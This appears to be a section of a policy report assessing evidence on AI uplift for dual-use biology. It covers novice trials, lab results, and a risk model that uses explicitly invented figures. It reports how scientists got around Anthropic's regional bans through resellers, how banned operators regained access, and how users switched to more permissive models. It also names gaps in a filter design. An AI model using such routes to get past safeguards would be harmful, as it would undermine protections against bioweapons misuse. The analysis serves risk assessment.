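*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems. Ten people with backgrounds in fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, using language models on every other task. The other 47, who had STEM backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with or without models. Everyone could search the internet, and those with models could compare answers from several, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

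The models raised novices' average accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones. Accuracy was about 3.4 times as high. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1 percent with the internet alone and 27.7 percent with models, while experts without AI scored 22.2 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

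Models working alone often beat novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 percent, while novices using models scored 25.3 percent. A novice who copied every answer from that model would have nearly doubled their score without understanding the answers. The study therefore shows that novices can obtain expert answers, but they would need more than the answers to act on them.

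Much of the help may also have been in finding the right source. On one long virology task, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the groups did about equally well (53.4 percent with models, 58.2 percent without). This is weak evidence, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

### Novices in a laboratory

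In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the research organisation Active Site tested whether such help carries over to physical work. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half came from biological fields, about a third from other STEM fields, and the rest from outside STEM. Most would count as novices under Anthropic's or OpenAI's wording.

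Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks, three of which together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers stated the goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out the methods and pick the right materials from a long inventory. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The assessors did not know who had used a model.

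| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The difference on the main outcome could easily have been due to chance. The strongest sign that the models helped came from cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), where the difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but was significant among those who attended regularly. But this was one of several comparisons, and making more comparisons raises the chance that one looks significant by luck.

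Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have helped modestly, or not at all, within the eight weeks. But Anthropic's 2024 threshold allowed a novice up to a year, and participants who had reached a later step might have finished in that time.

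The trial gives stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. It was designed with the expectation that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group would complete the central tasks, and outside forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. The results are hard to reconcile with gains of that size. But so few people completed the tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

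A small pilot points slightly the other way. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common procedure with bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 26 percent of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with o1 had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's total as three, but its account of the separate attempts implies two. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, so the pilot doesn't show what either group could have done without that help.

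### Why the results differ

A participant in a written test can pass on a model's answer, but in a laboratory they have to carry it out, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem well enough for the model to help. Test questions already contain the right terms and details because experts usually write them, whereas novices in a laboratory have to supply these themselves.

The participants' experience in the Active Site trial supports this explanation. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often gave them wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, errors that a novice could not easily spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. People with models lost some confidence in them between the second and eighth weeks, while people without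 models became surer that a model would have helped. Heavier users of the models did no better at cell culture than lighter users.

Some of these obstacles may shrink. The models in the trial dated from mid-2025, more than a year behind the best available now, and participants had only four hours of training in using such models. Automation could also turn some manual work into computer work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an experiment in which a robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. A novice with access to such equipment would need less manual skill, so the computer-based studies would better indicate what that person could do.

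Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the need for hands-on knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case is a good reason not to assume that only people with laboratory training can follow a difficult procedure. But living organisms, unlike explosives, can die or change at any stage, and the Active Site trial tested biological work directly.

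The laboratory result deserves more weight for thresholds that refer to making a weapon, although it covers only part of that work. The researchers supplied a working laboratory, did not test the acquisition of materials and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. A model might help more with the parts left out. Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4 found that novices wrote much better plans for acquiring a weapon, but it did not test whether they could carry them out.

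### What trained people can do with the same answers

Chan and colleagues expect AI to help people in different ways depending on their skill. They think people with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields can use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. This is a plausible reading of scattered studies, but few experiments have tested it by giving people of different skill levels the same task.

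OpenAI ran one such experiment with GPT-4 in 2024, using 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now very old. In Anthropic's later trials, models improved biologists' written plans. These results suggest that models can help experts too, but they come from the developers and again cover only written work.

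Chan and colleagues report that the leading model on the virology test scored 43.8 percent, while virologists answering questions in their own specialties scored 22.1 percent. A model that scores about twice as high as specialists could presumably help even them. Chan and colleagues also cite an AI system that helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. This shows that people with some training can turn a model's advice into results, but not how well they would have done without it.

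No published trial seems to compare trained biologists working in a laboratory with and without a model. This is a serious gap that the novice trial cannot fill. If a lack of practical skill keeps novices from using good advice, people who already have that skill may gain more from the same model.

Claims about how much AI would help states rest mostly on argument. Chan and colleagues expect state programs to improve by a smaller proportion because they start from a high level, but a modest improvement could still matter more in absolute terms because states have specialists, equipment and private data. An article summarised by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) is more sceptical of the danger. It argues that AI can lower some barriers, but that the main bottlenecks are real-world testing and delivery, and that states have long struggled to find military uses for biological weapons.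 If that is right, a model that only speeds up early research would change little for a state.

### The scientists Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases of scientists who had used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. All the scientists had bypassed controls, such as Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries, to reach Claude.

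The investigation began when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists. It banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days and later used more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse.

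Another researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters limited this person to two of its weakest models, and the company judged that the models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. A customer of a different reseller used Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The filters allowed that work because the application focused on weakening the virus. The filters also allowed most of the work in the remaining two cases, in which researchers used Claude to design or modify toxins with possible medical uses.

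Anthropic's explanation for the toxin cases is that it had designed the filter to keep novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. The users in these cases were trained scientists working on new compounds, so they fell outside both parts of that description. Here, the definition of the threat actor affected what people could get from a model.

The cases show that trained people with laboratories and state support went to considerable trouble to get access to these models, but not that anyone was building a weapon. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quoted Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who had reviewed the document, as describing "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". But Anthropic called the people involved working scientists and said it did not assert that they intended harm. It added that researchers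 in such programs may not know the purpose of their own work, as happened in the Soviet program Biopreparat.

Evading Anthropic's regional ban is weak evidence of bad intent, because ordinary scientists in blocked countries also have reason to do it. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

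It is also unclear from the cases how much Claude helped or how common such use is. Nobody compared the scientists' progress with what they would have achieved without the model, and Anthropic made its estimates of uplift itself. It chose notable examples, and in biology it deliberately reported users who hid their aims, so the absence of novices from the five cases doesn't mean that novices are not trying.

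Outsiders cannot easily check the account, because Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and some technical details. It had good reasons, including the risk to people who may be innocent. But it also used the cases to argue for offering advanced biological abilities only to vetted users, a policy it has a commercial interest in. ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) quoted the computer scientist John Thickstun on a related problem, that AI companies are making judgments for all of society without democratic oversight. An independent body with access to the records could test Anthropic's interpretation without publishing the names.

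### The skill and resources of past attackers

Past attempts suggest that money and degrees may not be enough to succeed with biological weapons. According to *Bioweapons*, an online research report with no named author, the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had a budget of $1 billion and scientists with doctorates, yet could not successfully deploy anthrax or botulinum toxin. The group had more success with chemistry, killing people with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. According to a review on Eukaryote Writes Blog, a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares Aum with American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs. She attributes their disappointing results partly to secrecy, which makes complicated projects harder to manage, and to the loss of knowledge that exists only in people's heads. A model might replace some of that knowledge, but it would not remove the need for secrecy.

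The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the sender was an expert with little money of his own but access to an excellent laboratory. Anthropic's novice threshold would not cover him, while Google DeepMind's might, depending on whether an employer's equipment counts as a resource. Life scientists interviewed for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a Swiss study, considered the letters the only large-scale misuse connected with research so far.

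These cases are too few to estimate a rate, and they come from a time when expertise was scarce. If a lack of expertise has kept novices from trying, few past attackers would be novices, and we could infer little from these cases about who will try once models make expertise easy to get.

### Many novices or a few teams

The argument for focusing on novices starts with how many of them there are. The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and assumes that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. On that view, a model that supplies the missing expertise removes the public's main protection.

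The opposing argument is that a weapons project has many stages, and the people most likely to complete them all already have skill and support. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, by almauroni, quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who object to what they call an excessive focus on the "lone wolf virus terrorist". They think this focus leaves threats from states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined.

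Sandberg and Nelson (2020) use a simple model in *Who Should We Fear More* to show how both arguments can be right under different conditions. When an attack requires many steps, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though there are far more weak ones. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

Suppose a novice has a 50 percent chance of passing each step and a trained team has a 90 percent chance. With ten steps, the novice succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts and the team about once in three, so even if 100 novices try for every team, the teams cause more successful attacks. With three steps, the novice succeeds one time in eight and the team about three times in four, so the 100 novices cause about 17 times as many successful attacks as the team. An AI model that removes steps, such as by automating them, therefore raises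 the share of successful attacks that come from novices.

The risk a model adds depends on how many actors there are, how likely each one is to try, and how much the model changes their chance of success. The following figures are invented.

| Actor | Number | Chance of trying in a year | Success without and with the model | Added successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.009 |
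| Trained teams | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% and 10% | 0.05 |
| State programs | 20 | 1 in 100 | 50% and 55% | 0.01 |

The model makes novices ten times as likely to succeed and teams only twice as likely, but the teams account for most of the added attacks. If novices' success rate rises to 1 percent instead, they add about 0.1 attacks per year, twice as many as the teams. If only one team in 10,000 tries, the teams add 0.005 attacks per year, the fewest of any group. The result also depends on the severity of the attacks. If a novice's attack kills 1,000 people on average and a team's kills 50,000, then under the original figures novices add 9 expected deaths per year and teams add 2,500.

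Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a similar calculation with estimates drawn from case studies, interviews and forecasts. The calculation covers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. He considered a future AI system that raises the share of STEM graduates able to make such a virus from 1 to 11 percent, raises the share of PhD-level laboratory biologists able to do so from 20 to 40 percent, and helps both groups plan an attack. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 per year. The 1.0 percent estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 0.15 to 13 percent.

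Under Righetti's central estimates, STEM graduates account for roughly 70 percent of the added risk and the biologists for at most a tenth. This is the best quantitative case for a novice threshold, but it depends on the assumed rise of ten percentage points among STEM graduates. The Active Site trial, which he later co-authored, found no such rise on a simpler version of the work. The calculation also leaves out states and larger groups, so it cannot show that novices matter more than those actors.

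A novice threshold is still reasonable, since a small improvement spread over millions of people can add up to a large risk. The evidence is much weaker for using novices' results alone to decide when safeguards begin. Models may give trained teams dangerous help while most novices still fail in the laboratory, and a company that tests only novices would then recognize the danger late.

Better trials could narrow the uncertainty more easily for trained people than for novices. In the invented table, novices overtake teams once the model adds half a percentage point to their success. Detecting a rise of that size, from the trial's 6.6 percent to 7.1 percent, would take about 40,000 people in each group. If half of a group of trained biologists could finish the same tasks unaided, about 90 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 70 percent.
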